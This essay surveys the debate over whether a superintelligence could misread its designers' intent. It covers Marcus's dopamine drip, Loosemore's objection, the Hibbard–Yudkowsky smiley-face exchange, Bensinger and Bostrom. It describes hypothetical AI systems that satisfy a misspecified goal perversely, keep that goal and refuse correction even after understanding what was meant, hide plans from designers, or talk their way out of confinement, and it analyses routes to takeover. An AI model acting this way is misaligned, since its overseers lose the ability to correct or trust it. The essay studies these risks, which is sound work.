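# The objection that a superintelligence could not misread what its designers wanted

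## The dopamine-drip scenario and the objection to it

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe involve a machine that follows its makers' instructions, without hostility, and produces results none of them wanted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a short example in "Moral Machines", a November 2012 article in *The New Yorker*. An all-powerful computer told to maximize human pleasure, he wrote, "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip" (dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, popularly linked with pleasure). He compared the outcome to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and to a genie who grants what people ask for rather than what they truly desire.

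Critics reply that a computer clever enough to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be clever enough to know that nobody meant that. This is called the dumb-superintelligence objection because, according to the critics, the scenario needs a machine that is both brilliant and stupid. The people who make the objection are the objectors, and those who defend the risk arguments against it are the proponents. One objector, Richard Loosemore, quoted Marcus's line in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) as one of several scenarios he set out to refute.

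Luke Muehlhauser gives a more detailed version of the scenario in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on keeping very capable AI safe. His machine is a superintelligence, which he defines, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Muehlhauser suggests that such a machine, with the goal of maximizing human happiness, might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build and maintain a world that suits the wants people have now.

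He applies the same reasoning to similar goals. A machine that minimizes human suffering might kill everyone, since without humans there is no human suffering. If the goal is to satisfy people's desires, or to maximize the well-being they report, the machine could again rewire people to be content living in jars, or kill them and make replacements that are. The problem is not specific to happiness, because for each of these goals some horrible outcome that takes few resources scores as well as a pleasant one that takes many.

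The superintelligence in the jar scenario acts without malice. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the danger to indifference, since people need scarce resources to live and a machine may have other uses for those resources. Muehlhauser explains the jars by what he calls "literalness". A superintelligence, he writes, will decide by "the mechanisms it is designed with, not the hopes its designers had in mind". His remark separates designer intent, which is what the people who built or instructed a system wanted it to do, from the specified goal, which is the goal they actually built into it. Ordinary talk about "what we told the machine to do" conflates the two, but they differ in the jar scenario.

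They come apart easily, even for sentences that sound safe. When Muehlhauser announced the first version of his text on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the title *Singularity FAQ*, a reader picked out his claim that a machine with orders not to thwart human desires could simply rewire the desires. Surely not, the reader objected, since people also desire to keep the desires they have. Another commenter answered by trying to turn the order into a rule that a machine could apply, and found three candidates:

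- Rate a future by whether the people living in it get what they want. The machine then gains by making people easy to please.
- Rate a future by the desires that people hold on the day someone switches the machine on. From then on no one's change of mind counts.
- Rate a future by the desires of whoever is alive at the moment of rating. Today's machine, judging by today's desires, then has a reason to remove the part of itself that would update them, and it ends up with the previous rule.

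The first reader still objected that people also want to be able to change their minds, so the second rule ought to protect that ability. The commenter replied that the machine would then have every incentive to steer people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, by means they had not thought to forbid, such as very persuasive conversation. This informal exchange settles nothing about real systems, but it explains why proponents treat writing the goal as a technical problem in its own right. They call this problem value specification, which means writing down, or otherwise obtaining, a usable function that rates outcomes as humans would. MIRI describes it as supplying autonomous systems with the intended goals. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Louie Helm drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that the task is hard because human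 values are complex.

### The objection in four steps

The objection is that a machine able to overpower humanity would have to understand the world, including people, at least as well as people do. Such a machine could not take "make us happy" to mean "put us on a drip", and if it somehow did, it would notice the mistake and correct it.

Loosemore finds "a glaring inconsistency" in describing a machine as intelligent enough to be unstoppable while also saying it believes that benevolence toward humanity might involve forcing something on people violently against their will. He points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to put the human race in jars for its own happiness, and he finds it odd that Muehlhauser should expect the same proposal from a superintelligence.

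Part of the problem was the wording of the text that Loosemore quoted. It described a machine with "motivations of benevolence towards humanity", and it is hard to see how a machine that was benevolent in the ordinary sense could want to put anyone in a jar. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What is your probability estimate that an AI would be a psychopath* defended the scenario but disliked the wording for this reason, and preferred "apparently benevolent". The text now has "superficially benevolent motivations", which removes the contradiction. Loosemore's larger puzzle remains, because the machine is still supposed to combine enormous ability with a goal that its makers would immediately reject.

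Set out as an argument, the objection has four steps:

1. A system that takes over the world must have a great understanding of the world.
2. A great understanding of the world includes an understanding of designer intent.
3. A system that sees a mismatch between designer intent and its specified goal corrects the mismatch.
4. A system with gross misreadings of what people want would have shown them while it was still weak, and its designers would have caught them.

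The conclusion is that no system will both take over the world and misread, or persist in misreading, what its designers wanted.

The first two steps appear in a 2006 reply by the researcher Bill Hibbard, which Loosemore quotes with approval. Hibbard was answering a scenario in which a machine with a goal based on human smiles covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He complained that the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The third step comes from Loosemore himself, who predicted in 2014 that such an unstable system would most likely detect the contradiction in its own design at once and modify itself to become safe. He was more guarded later, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he expected the system to make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer". The fourth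 step comes from his first article on the subject, in 2012, where he argued that a system so confused about its goal would never have become powerful.

Steps 1 to 3 form a chain, so a proponent can break it by refuting any one of them. Steps 1 and 2 concern what a system would know, while step 3 concerns what it would do with that knowledge, so evidence for the first two need not support the third. Step 4 is separate from the chain because it depends on what the builders of a weak system would observe and how they would respond. A proponent who has refuted step 3 must therefore still answer step 4, and an objector who gives up step 4 can still rely on the other three. The following sections test these steps and their assumptions about design and testing.

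### Utility functions, seed AI and the orthogonality thesis

Much of the dispute about step 3 concerns machines with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The machine tries to maximize the expected value of that number, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results. Loosemore includes this component in his description of the designs he attacks, so the two sides mean the same thing on this point at least.

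An example with invented figures shows how the jars could score higher. Suppose the utility function is the average happiness people report, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the machine is choosing between two plans. The first plan, to improve medicine and reduce poverty, has a 90% chance of raising the average to 8 and a 10% chance of leaving it at 6. The second, to put everyone in jars, has an 80% chance of raising the average to 10 and a 20% chance of going wrong and lowering it to 5.

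| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and less poverty | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 | 7.8 |
| Jars | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 | 9.0 |

A machine that maximizes this function chooses the jars. It would do so even if it knew with complete certainty that its designers would be horrified, because the function contains no term for their horror and both figures stay the same. Proponents consider this the central point. An objector can answer that the example is rigged, since no competent engineer would let a machine act on that sum alone. The arithmetic cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which machines people would build.

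It also matters when the goal is written. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that such an explosion could destroy everything people value if it ran uncontrolled, and would benefit humanity enormously if people controlled it. Many proponents pictured it as starting from a seed AI, a weaker first system that humans write and that then improves itself into a superintelligence. On that picture, people write the goal at the beginning, for a system that may not yet understand them, and the understanding in step 2 arrives only later. This leaves open whether that understanding would have any influence on a goal the system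 already had.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal.

### The disputants and the exchanges, 2006 to 2023

Most of the early proponents had ties to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which was later renamed MIRI. Muehlhauser ran it for several years, and Rob Bensinger, who wrote the best-known reply to Loosemore, later worked there. Loosemore was an outsider with an academic post at Wells College and his own views about how to build a mind. He thought the institute's researchers were frightening the public with machines that no sensible engineer would design. Marcus took no part in the quarrel that grew out of his example, though his article linked to one of the institute's papers, as the LessWrong post *“Moral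 Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper* pointed out.

The dispute began in 2006, before the dopamine-drip scenario appeared, when Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about the smiley faces. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in publications of 2008 and 2011. Marcus's article appeared in November 2012, and Loosemore answered it the same year with an article calling the idea of a dumb superintelligence a fallacy. In a 2013 essay, Bensinger granted that a superintelligence would understand its makers but denied that it would therefore obey them. Loosemore set out his case at greater length in the *Maverick Nanny* paper, for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford in March 2014. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a longer version that July, and in 2015 he took the argument to LessWrong, where he and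 Bensinger debated it in the comments. Better-known figures have restated the objection since then, including the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2018. In 2023 Matthew Barnett reopened the question with evidence that the earlier writers did not have, the behaviour of large language models. He argued that value specification was proving easier than proponents had led people to expect.

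## Whether the power to take over implies understanding

Steps 1 and 2 together imply that a machine strong enough to overpower humanity would know what its designers wanted. Hibbard made this claim while defending his proposal to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed this instead of controlling machines by laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He rejected such laws because he thought laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them.

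He proposed to build this emotion in two stages. Engineers would first train relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not. Learning from rewards and penalties is called reinforcement learning. Hibbard warned that the simple goal of maximizing average human happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

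### The quarrel over smiley faces

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had much the same argument in May 2003, on a mailing list called SL4, before the smiley-face example came up in 2006. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a goal based on happy faces and voices. Hibbard (2003), in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this described a crude reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he wrote, uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts from warmth and milk and grows richer as the baby learns about her. He also wrote that he loved to hear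 happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which quoted the 2001 proposal as an example of a technical failure. He asked whether a neural network that had learned to recognize smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligence whose goal was defined by that network might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) replied with the charge of contradiction that Loosemore later quoted. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn to tell a smiley face from a human face, and that face recognition systems were already identifying individuals in surveillance video.

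The two men also argued about the draft by email that June. On 5 June 2006, Hibbard complained that the chapter attacked an idea he had moved beyond, and on 7 June he repudiated the claim that engineers should hard-wire the recognition of human emotions. He was not sure that the old design would fail. If people would be happier in other physical forms, he suggested, a superintelligence might understand this and modify itself so that it still recognized them as human. But if the machine was going to update its idea of a human anyway, he saw no reason not to design it to keep learning from the start. He repudiated the claim for this reason, not because of the smiley faces. On 15 June, he said that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

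In Hibbard's replacement design, published in 2004, the machine never stops learning what human happiness is. One set of processes learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and its reward is the agreement of the people it currently recognizes. Another set learns how to act, and its reward is the happiness that the first set recognizes. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He argued that the machine could now fill the galaxy with tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" if it counted the chirping as human agreement. Hibbard had dropped the proposal that Yudkowsky quoted, but they still disagreed because each thought the other had missed a general point about learning.

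### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky makes his general point most clearly in an email of 12 June 2006. Any computer can tell a picture of a smiley face from a photograph of a smiling woman by comparing the two files, which contain different numbers, so Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell them apart. But classifying the pictures also requires a boundary between categories, and nothing in the pictures determines where the machine's makers wanted that boundary to be.

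His example had a training set of fifteen items. Three were smiles, labelled "plus", and twelve were dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". Many rules fit all fifteen labels. The table compares two invented rules and shows how each would label a smiley face built out of molecules, which was not in the training set.

| Item | Label the designers want | Rule A: "a living person is smiling" | Rule B: "an upturned curve below two round spots" |
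|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiling people (training) | plus | plus | plus |
| 12 dogs, cats, boats and a car (training) | minus | minus | minus |
| 1 molecular smiley face (new) | minus | minus | plus |

Both rules score fifteen out of fifteen in training, so if the learning process settled on Rule B, the designers would see no sign of trouble.

Suppose they now make this rule the goal of a much more capable machine, which tries to bring about as many "plus" items as it can. Its world model, meaning everything it has learned about how the world works, can be excellent. It can include the chemistry for building the molecular faces, a good estimate of how many a planet's worth of matter would yield, and the facts that no person is present in any of them and that the designers would be appalled. The machine uses all of this to choose and carry out a plan, but it evaluates the plan by counting the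 items that Rule B labels "plus". The world model includes the knowledge that the designers would say "minus", but this design has no step that passes that knowledge to the rule.

Proponents answer the charge of contradiction by arguing that Hibbard's two assumptions conflict only if the machine uses the same faculty to control the galaxy and to decide what counts as a smile. If the goal classifier and the world model are separate, the classifier can be crude while the world model is accurate. Hibbard's own 2001 proposal separated them. Relatively simple machines would first learn about happiness, and engineers would then hard-wire the result into complex ones.

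Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Magical Categories* that whether a learner avoids Rule B does not depend on how powerful it is. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule that sorts images into "plus" and "minus" can put each possible image in either group, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Any realistic number of labelled examples is consistent with an enormous number of these rules. Which one the machine adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others, and this may not match the preferences of the people who chose the examples.

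Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, though he admitted that he had never found an original source for it and that it might not be true. In the story, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest, trained a neural network on half of each, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. In the emails, Yudkowsky claimed that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if given the same photographs.

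That claim is right about the photographs but less convincing about a superintelligence, which would have far more to learn from than 200 photographs. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made this point in the comments under *Magical Categories*. The tank network had learned from a few examples with an obvious bias. A very intelligent machine could draw on vast amounts of information from many sources, and Legg expected it to form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, including things that people cannot define well themselves. Legg thought it might still turn the world into happy faces if someone gave it that goal, but not by accident.

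Yudkowsky gave two replies. The first was that there is no single correct set of categories for a clever enough machine to find, since an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and which of these matters depends on what someone wants to do with it. In the second, he accepted Legg's prediction and used it against Hibbard. If a superintelligence does not confuse smiling faces with happiness, then one rewarded for smiling faces will go on pursuing smiling faces. He argued in the post itself that even a flawless smile detector would not help, because the machine could satisfy it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

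Legg had an answer to this as well. He suspected that once a machine has a good model of happiness, engineers could open up its "brain", find the model and connect it to the goal. This may turn out to be possible, but the machine's understanding only provides the model, and the engineers would still have to connect it to the goal.

Hibbard's last email contains a similar condition. He argued that people agree about categories well enough to know what others mean, and agree almost unanimously about what a human is. He concluded that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". He may well be right about a machine with that value. But a designer has to supply the value and specify what counts as a human agreeing, which is the point the example of the molecular loudspeakers was meant to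 make.

### Loosemore's claim that dumb machines are no threat

Loosemore's 2012 article, "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", argued that a machine that could not see the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting everyone on a dopamine drip would also fail to understand most other subtle things about the universe. He said it would not know that a huge electric current through its own circuits would burn them out, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. He wrote, "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat." The article also made the claim about the machine's development that became step 4.

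The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016) that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb. He thinks such machines can harm individual people but do not endanger humanity.

Loosemore's argument works well against a machine that is ignorant of what its designers meant, but the proponents' machine need not be ignorant. In the example above, it knows that its designers would reject the molecular faces, and it would also know about electric currents and weapons. Loosemore's test is whether the machine can understand the difference between pleasure and a drip, and this machine would pass. His later version fits it better, because by 2015 he was describing the machines in these scenarios as "logically incoherent", and a machine can be incoherent without lacking any information.

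### Whether understanding is one ability or several

Loosemore's inference about the ignorant machine also needs the premise that a machine that fails to understand people would fail to understand everything else. A machine learns about electric currents and human wishes from different evidence, and nobody has shown that it must learn both equally well.

Commenters argued about this at length under *Magical Categories*, years after the post appeared. One pointed out that nobody expects a superintelligence to have a mysterious blind spot about falconry or mining engineering, and asked why it should have one about morality. The same commenter made a good point about the fear that people would try to confine a dangerous machine and it would talk its way out. A machine that can do this must have a detailed grasp of human concepts, and one without that grasp would be easy to confine.

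Bensinger answered that intelligence in general does not guarantee skill at understanding a particular kind of mind. He wrote that the average chimpanzee is better than the average human at predicting what chimpanzees will do. The example supports him less than it seems to, because a primatologist with years of field records might do better than the average human and perhaps better than the chimpanzee. A superintelligence would have equivalent records for people in nearly everything they have written.

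He had a stronger argument about an earlier stage. A machine could be good enough at programming to build more capable machines while still understanding human values badly, because the two skills are different. Bensinger thought this might describe a seed AI. Step 2 would then be false of the seed AI, whose goal people write, even if it became true of the system that grew out of it.

Whether step 2 holds for the finished machine depends partly on how it takes over. If it wins by persuasion, bribery or deceit, it needs to predict people closely, which it could hardly do without knowing what they want. If it wins by inventing a weapon or a new manufacturing technology, most of the knowledge it needs is about physics and engineering. Even then it would have to expect resistance. A machine that hides its plan from its designers must have worked out that they would object, and knowing that means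 knowing a good deal about what they wanted. So the more cunning the machine in a scenario is, the harder it is for a proponent to deny that it understands its designers' intent.

Proponents who use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence have little room to deny that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, because the definition covers social skills. Hibbard also required a super-intelligent machine to understand people. He expected it to hold conversations with billions of them at once, and he treated its ability to understand their thoughts as its defining feature.

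Understanding also comes in degrees. Bensinger observed that a superintelligence would estimate the number of atoms in his fingernail better than he could, but might never get the exact number. Recognizing that people don't want the smiley faces or the dopamine drip takes little precision, since nearly everybody would reject them at once. *Magical Categories* gives a harder case, the American patient Terri Schiavo, who was still breathing although much of her brain had gone. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder, because the Greeks never had to decide such a case. Where people have not made up their minds, there may not yet be any designer intent for a machine to discover. Proponents therefore have reason to doubt that a machine could infer all of human morality from the evidence, but no reason to think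 it would be confused about the drip.

### The singularity paradox and the two senses of "intelligence"

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls it the "singularity paradox" that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense". He says that researchers who worry about superintelligence often give this as their main reason for thinking that humanity may be in danger.

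The paradox depends on what "common sense" includes. In ordinary speech, a person with common sense knows that nobody who asks to be happy wants a permanent drip, and also acts on that knowledge. People who have the knowledge usually do act on it, but the machine in the scenario does not. It seems equally odd to call such a machine dumb or to credit it with common sense. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky suggested why the word "dumb" comes to mind. AI researchers tend to measure stupidity by how far a result is from the one they wanted, so a machine with a different goal looks stupid to them however well it achieves that goal.

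In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned a similar observation into an objection to the whole risk argument. As they state it, the argument rests on the premise that machines may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of them, and on the orthogonality thesis. They hold that the first premise needs general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about what to aim at. The orthogonality thesis, they say, needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow, and if it keeps one meaning, at least one premise is false. Müller and Cannon still accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

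A proponent can reply by using the instrumental sense of "intelligence" in both premises. A chess program beats its opponents without evaluating whether chess is worth playing, and a machine equally good at achieving a goal in the world might defeat people without evaluating whether the goal was worth having. Many proponents follow Legg and Marcus Hutter in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, both premises are at least about the same thing.

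Müller and Cannon's defenders could answer that chess is a poor comparison, because a chess program works inside fixed rules, while a machine that takes over the world has to revise its methods and assumptions constantly. They could add that it would be strange if such a machine could examine everything except its final goal. A proponent of the takeover scenario can accept that the machine might think about its goal at length, compare it with what its designers wanted and describe the difference accurately. The scenario only requires the machine to judge the result by the goal it already has. Step 3 addresses whether it would do so, which no definition of intelligence can settle in advance.

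### What proponents concede

The leading proponents do not claim that a superintelligence would misunderstand its makers and, for example, put people on a drip because it thought they had asked for one. Yudkowsky accepted in 2006 that such a machine could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Bensinger wrote that it may make no sense to talk about "a superintelligence that's too dumb to understand human values", though he kept his exception for the seed AI.

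Yudkowsky denies that a superintelligence's knowledge would make the outcome safe. In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he retold the smiley-face story and wrote that "raw cognitive power does not intrinsically prevent this outcome". He appealed to Hume's Law, the principle that statements about what ought to be done do not follow from facts alone. Facts about what people want would therefore not be enough to give a machine the goal of providing it.

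## Whether a system that sees the mistake would correct it

Suppose a machine understands its makers. It is about to put everyone on the drip, and it could explain accurately how this differs from what they wanted. According to step 3, it would now correct itself. Bensinger argued against this step in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", a 2013 LessWrong post written partly in reply to Loosemore's article of the year before. Loosemore complained that the post answered a claim he had not made. Whether or not the post is fair to him, Bensinger explains at length in it why proponents think a system could see the mistake and not correct it.

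### A mock proof that friendliness is inevitable

The essay opens with a parody. A man summons a superintelligence and wishes for it to fulfil his values. He ends up in a heap of ashes, where he tries to work out what went wrong and considers three explanations:

- The machine was too stupid to understand the wish. But then it was no superintelligence.
- The machine was too weak to grant the wish. Then it was no superintelligence either.
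- The machine hated him. But a machine thrown together without much care would be indifferent to people, so somebody must have built the hatred in deliberately, and nobody did.

He has ruled out all three, so he concludes that the disaster cannot have happened. Bensinger writes that, on this reasoning, "friendly AI" (the proponents' term for an AI whose goals are good for people) is inevitable as long as someone remembers to tell the machine to be friendly. A machine that didn't understand the order would be too dumb to do harm, and one that did would be easy to make obey.

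The man's proof leaves out the possibility that the machine is clever, strong and free of malice but has no goal that depends on what he meant. He mentions indifference while dismissing hatred, but never considers it as an explanation. Bensinger blames stories about genies for making this possibility easy to miss. A genie in a story is either a malevolent trickster or an incompetent bumbler, and either way it is a sort of person, with a person's attitude to whoever makes the wish. A real wish machine might ignore spoken commands altogether. If it did respond, it would do so in whatever way best fitted the values it already had.

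A commenter on the essay offered a human parallel. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because sex produces offspring, yet people who know this still use birth control, and learning more evolutionary theory would not make them stop. The parallel is imperfect because natural selection has no intentions, whereas a machine's designers do and may be present. But it does show that a creature can know why it has a desire and still act on the desire rather than on the reason for it.

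### Three routes and seven difficulties

An objector can accept that indifference is possible and reply that it is easy to prevent. Bensinger quotes a LessWrong commenter who argued this using the proponents' stock example, a machine that destroys humanity because its goal is to make paperclips. If the machine knows that you wanted paperclips without anyone getting killed, the commenter wrote, you can program it to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". Bensinger treats this suggestion as one of three routes to a safe machine:

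- **Follow meaning.** Solve the general problem of what sentences mean, build a machine that follows the real meaning of instructions, and then tell it "Satisfy my preferences."
- **Find out preferences.** Solve the general problem of what a preference is, and program the machine directly to discover people's preferences and satisfy them.
- **Hold stated preferences.** Work out what people's preferences are, and write them into the machine.

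Designers who write the preferences into the machine must get all of the content right themselves. They can instead have the machine find out what the preferences are, but they must still define what counts as a preference. Giving the machine an instruction in ordinary English and having it work out the meaning seems to spare them even that, which is why the approach appeals to objectors. Bensinger raises seven difficulties for it.

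Four of the seven concern how hard it would be to get a machine to understand meaning in the first place:

- Meaning may be thousands of different problems, with no single method that works for all of them.
- Understanding what people say may require a detailed understanding of what they believe and value. The route through meaning would then include the problem of preferences and add a layer on top.
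- Even if the two problems are separate, language might be the harder one. It is recent in evolutionary terms, so it may be messier than value, vary more from person to person and depend more on culture.
- Even if language is the easier one, it may still be extraordinarily difficult, because no simple list of conditions captures what a sentence means, and people's concepts may be inconsistent or change over time.

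This group has held up poorly, since large language models have acquired a great deal of linguistic competence without anyone first solving a theory of meaning. Bensinger claimed only that linguistic competence was not clearly the right target and was neither easy nor solved, not that the route through preferences was clearly the best one. His claim about difficulty is now much weaker, but his doubt about whether linguistic competence is the right target remains.

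A fifth difficulty is that even a seed AI that understands its instructions has to *do* what they say, and Bensinger thinks the word "do" leaves "a lot of dangerous wiggle room". People who carry out a request responsibly keep to many unstated limits because they understand and care about what the speaker is trying to achieve. A machine that does not care about this can comply in ways that no decent assistant would. One commenter imagined a machine that prefers, above all, states of the world in which it understands what its owner means by "happy", and that satisfies this preference by rebuilding the owner as someone easier to understand.

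The last two difficulties are about timing. People have to code the ability to understand instructions into the seed AI, because at first it may be too simple to understand the instruction "start understanding instructions". They also can't ask a superintelligence what code to build it from, because it doesn't exist yet. Bensinger thought this last point caused particular confusion and spent much of the essay on it.

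### Why understanding may come too late

The timing argument goes like this:

1. People write the seed AI at a time when nothing exists that understands human values better than they do, and they cannot yet define those values themselves.
2. Their code includes the criteria by which the seed AI chooses between actions.
3. Rewriting its own code is one of these actions, so the seed AI uses the same criteria to choose its successor, and the successor does likewise.
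4. At some point in this series, a system comes to understand people very well, perhaps better than they understand themselves. Its predictions improve.
5. It still chooses by the criteria it has inherited, and these go back to what its makers understood on the day they wrote them.

The fourth and fifth steps are easier to see with a utility function. The machine picks the action with the highest expected utility, which depends on each outcome's probability and utility. Learning something changes the probabilities but not the utilities. The machine could also rewrite its utilities, but it would evaluate that action using the utilities it has now.

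In an example with invented figures, a machine's utility function counts smiling faces. If it keeps this function, it expects to produce 1,000 billion smiles. It could instead adopt the goal its designers had in mind. At first, it thinks there is a 50% chance that they wanted as many smiles as possible, in which case switching would lose no smiles, and a 50% chance that they wanted ordinary contented people, who would supply only 8 billion. Later it learns that they wanted contented people.

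| | Keep the function | Adopt the designers' goal |
|---|---|---|
| Before it understands them | 1,000 billion | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 8 = 504 billion |
| After it understands them | 1,000 billion | 8 billion |

The machine keeps its function whether or not it understands its designers. Understanding them makes the correction less attractive, because the machine can then calculate exactly how many smiles it would give up.

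A real system might not protect its goal so well through many rounds of rewriting. In a related LessWrong discussion, a commenter saw no reason to think that goals would stay stable under self-modification. But a goal that drifts at random is no more likely to drift towards what the designers intended than towards anything else, so this possibility does little to support step 3.

Bensinger argues that instructing the seed AI to drop its original values and become friendly once it is smart enough to understand friendliness would not be an easy way out. Somebody has to turn that instruction into code, and, as Yudkowsky had also argued, there is no ghost in the machine that reads the code and knows what the programmers meant. Programmers who cannot define friendliness have to use things they can define and expect to find alongside it, such as smiles or statements of approval. The system will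 then modify itself to meet those criteria. Bensinger writes that "we lose the world" if one of them is slightly off.

He accepts that there may be code that would make a machine care about its programmers' true intentions and keep rewriting itself to fit them better. A machine running that code would become friendly. But he thinks programmers who found it would have solved the problem of friendliness, not avoided it.

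A commenter answered that programming a machine to care about its programmer's intentions would still be a lot easier than programming in the intentions themselves. Bensinger's essay does not rule this out.

An address on an envelope is much shorter than a description of the person who lives there, and it works if it is correct. Another commenter pointed out that the programmer must also have intentions coherent enough for a machine to care about.

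### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) puts a programmer in the same position. The programmer is writing a seed AI to promote some human value, such as happiness, and needs a utility function that represents that value. Bostrom notes that justice, freedom or democracy would raise similar issues.

An IEET article about Bostrom's book describes several of his attempts to specify a goal for a machine. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine paralyses their faces into smiles. If the programmer forbids it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and keeps them on a permanent "bliss loop". Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies its goal in a destructive way that its makers did not foresee.

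He then imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must surely understand that nobody who asked for happiness meant to become an endlessly repeating recording of a drugged digital mind. He concedes the point: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But he adds that the machine's final goal is "to make us happy", and that following the programmers' intentions is no part of this goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the same answer using smiles as the example. The machine knows what you meant, but its goal is to make you smile.

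Bostrom's wording can obscure what the machine's goal is. A machine whose goal was to make people happy, in the ordinary sense, would have reason to reject the recording if nobody would call that happiness. The goal in his example must therefore be whatever the programmers' code specifies, which they have labelled "happiness" but which is something else.

Some readers think Bostrom is describing only the finished superintelligence, which understands what its makers wanted but isn't motivated by it. Others think he also implies that the seed AI had a poor concept of happiness when it received its goal, since a good one would have excluded the recording. If they are right, his example depends on the order of events in the same way as Bensinger's argument.

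### Mistakes of belief and mistakes of purpose

Step 3 is appealing partly because of the word "mistake". Finding and fixing mistakes is much of what intelligence is for, so it seems odd that a superintelligence would leave such a large one in place. A critic pressed this point in the comments on Bensinger's essay, arguing that to be dangerous at all, the machine must care about many things, including forming accurate beliefs and not getting caught. He asked why, if programmers can make it care about those things, it is harder to make it care about doing what people mean.

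Another commenter replied with the example of a program that moves a tennis racket. It uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of the ball, and its programmers want it to hit the ball back. When they run it, the racket dodges the ball every time, because someone has inserted a wrong instruction about what to do with the calculated path. The programmers are mistaken about what the program does, but its calculation is very accurate, so improving the physics would only make it better at dodging.

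Bensinger explained why a machine would tend to correct a wrong model of its surroundings but not a wrong idea of what is good for people. If its model is wrong, "reality will bite back" and its plans will fail, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve the model. But its plans can still succeed by its own measure when it is wrong about what is good for people. He asked how anyone could give human morality "teeth" of this kind.

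His answer explains why a machine left to itself would not correct its goal, but designers can penalize bad behaviour, at least while they can recognize it and the machine cannot stop them. The critic used a test of general intelligence suggested by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a robot attends university. He argued that such a robot would find it no harder to avoid stabbing or strangling other students than to take the stairs instead of jumping from the fourth floor. He may be right while engineers are repairing the robot and revising its code, because they would treat both the attack and the jump as failures. Once nobody can revise the code, only the jump would still set the robot back whatever its goal is.

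### If understanding comes first

The timing argument assumes that people fix the goal before the system understands what they want. Nothing about intelligence requires this order. Engineers could build a system that learns language and what people usually want before they give it a task.

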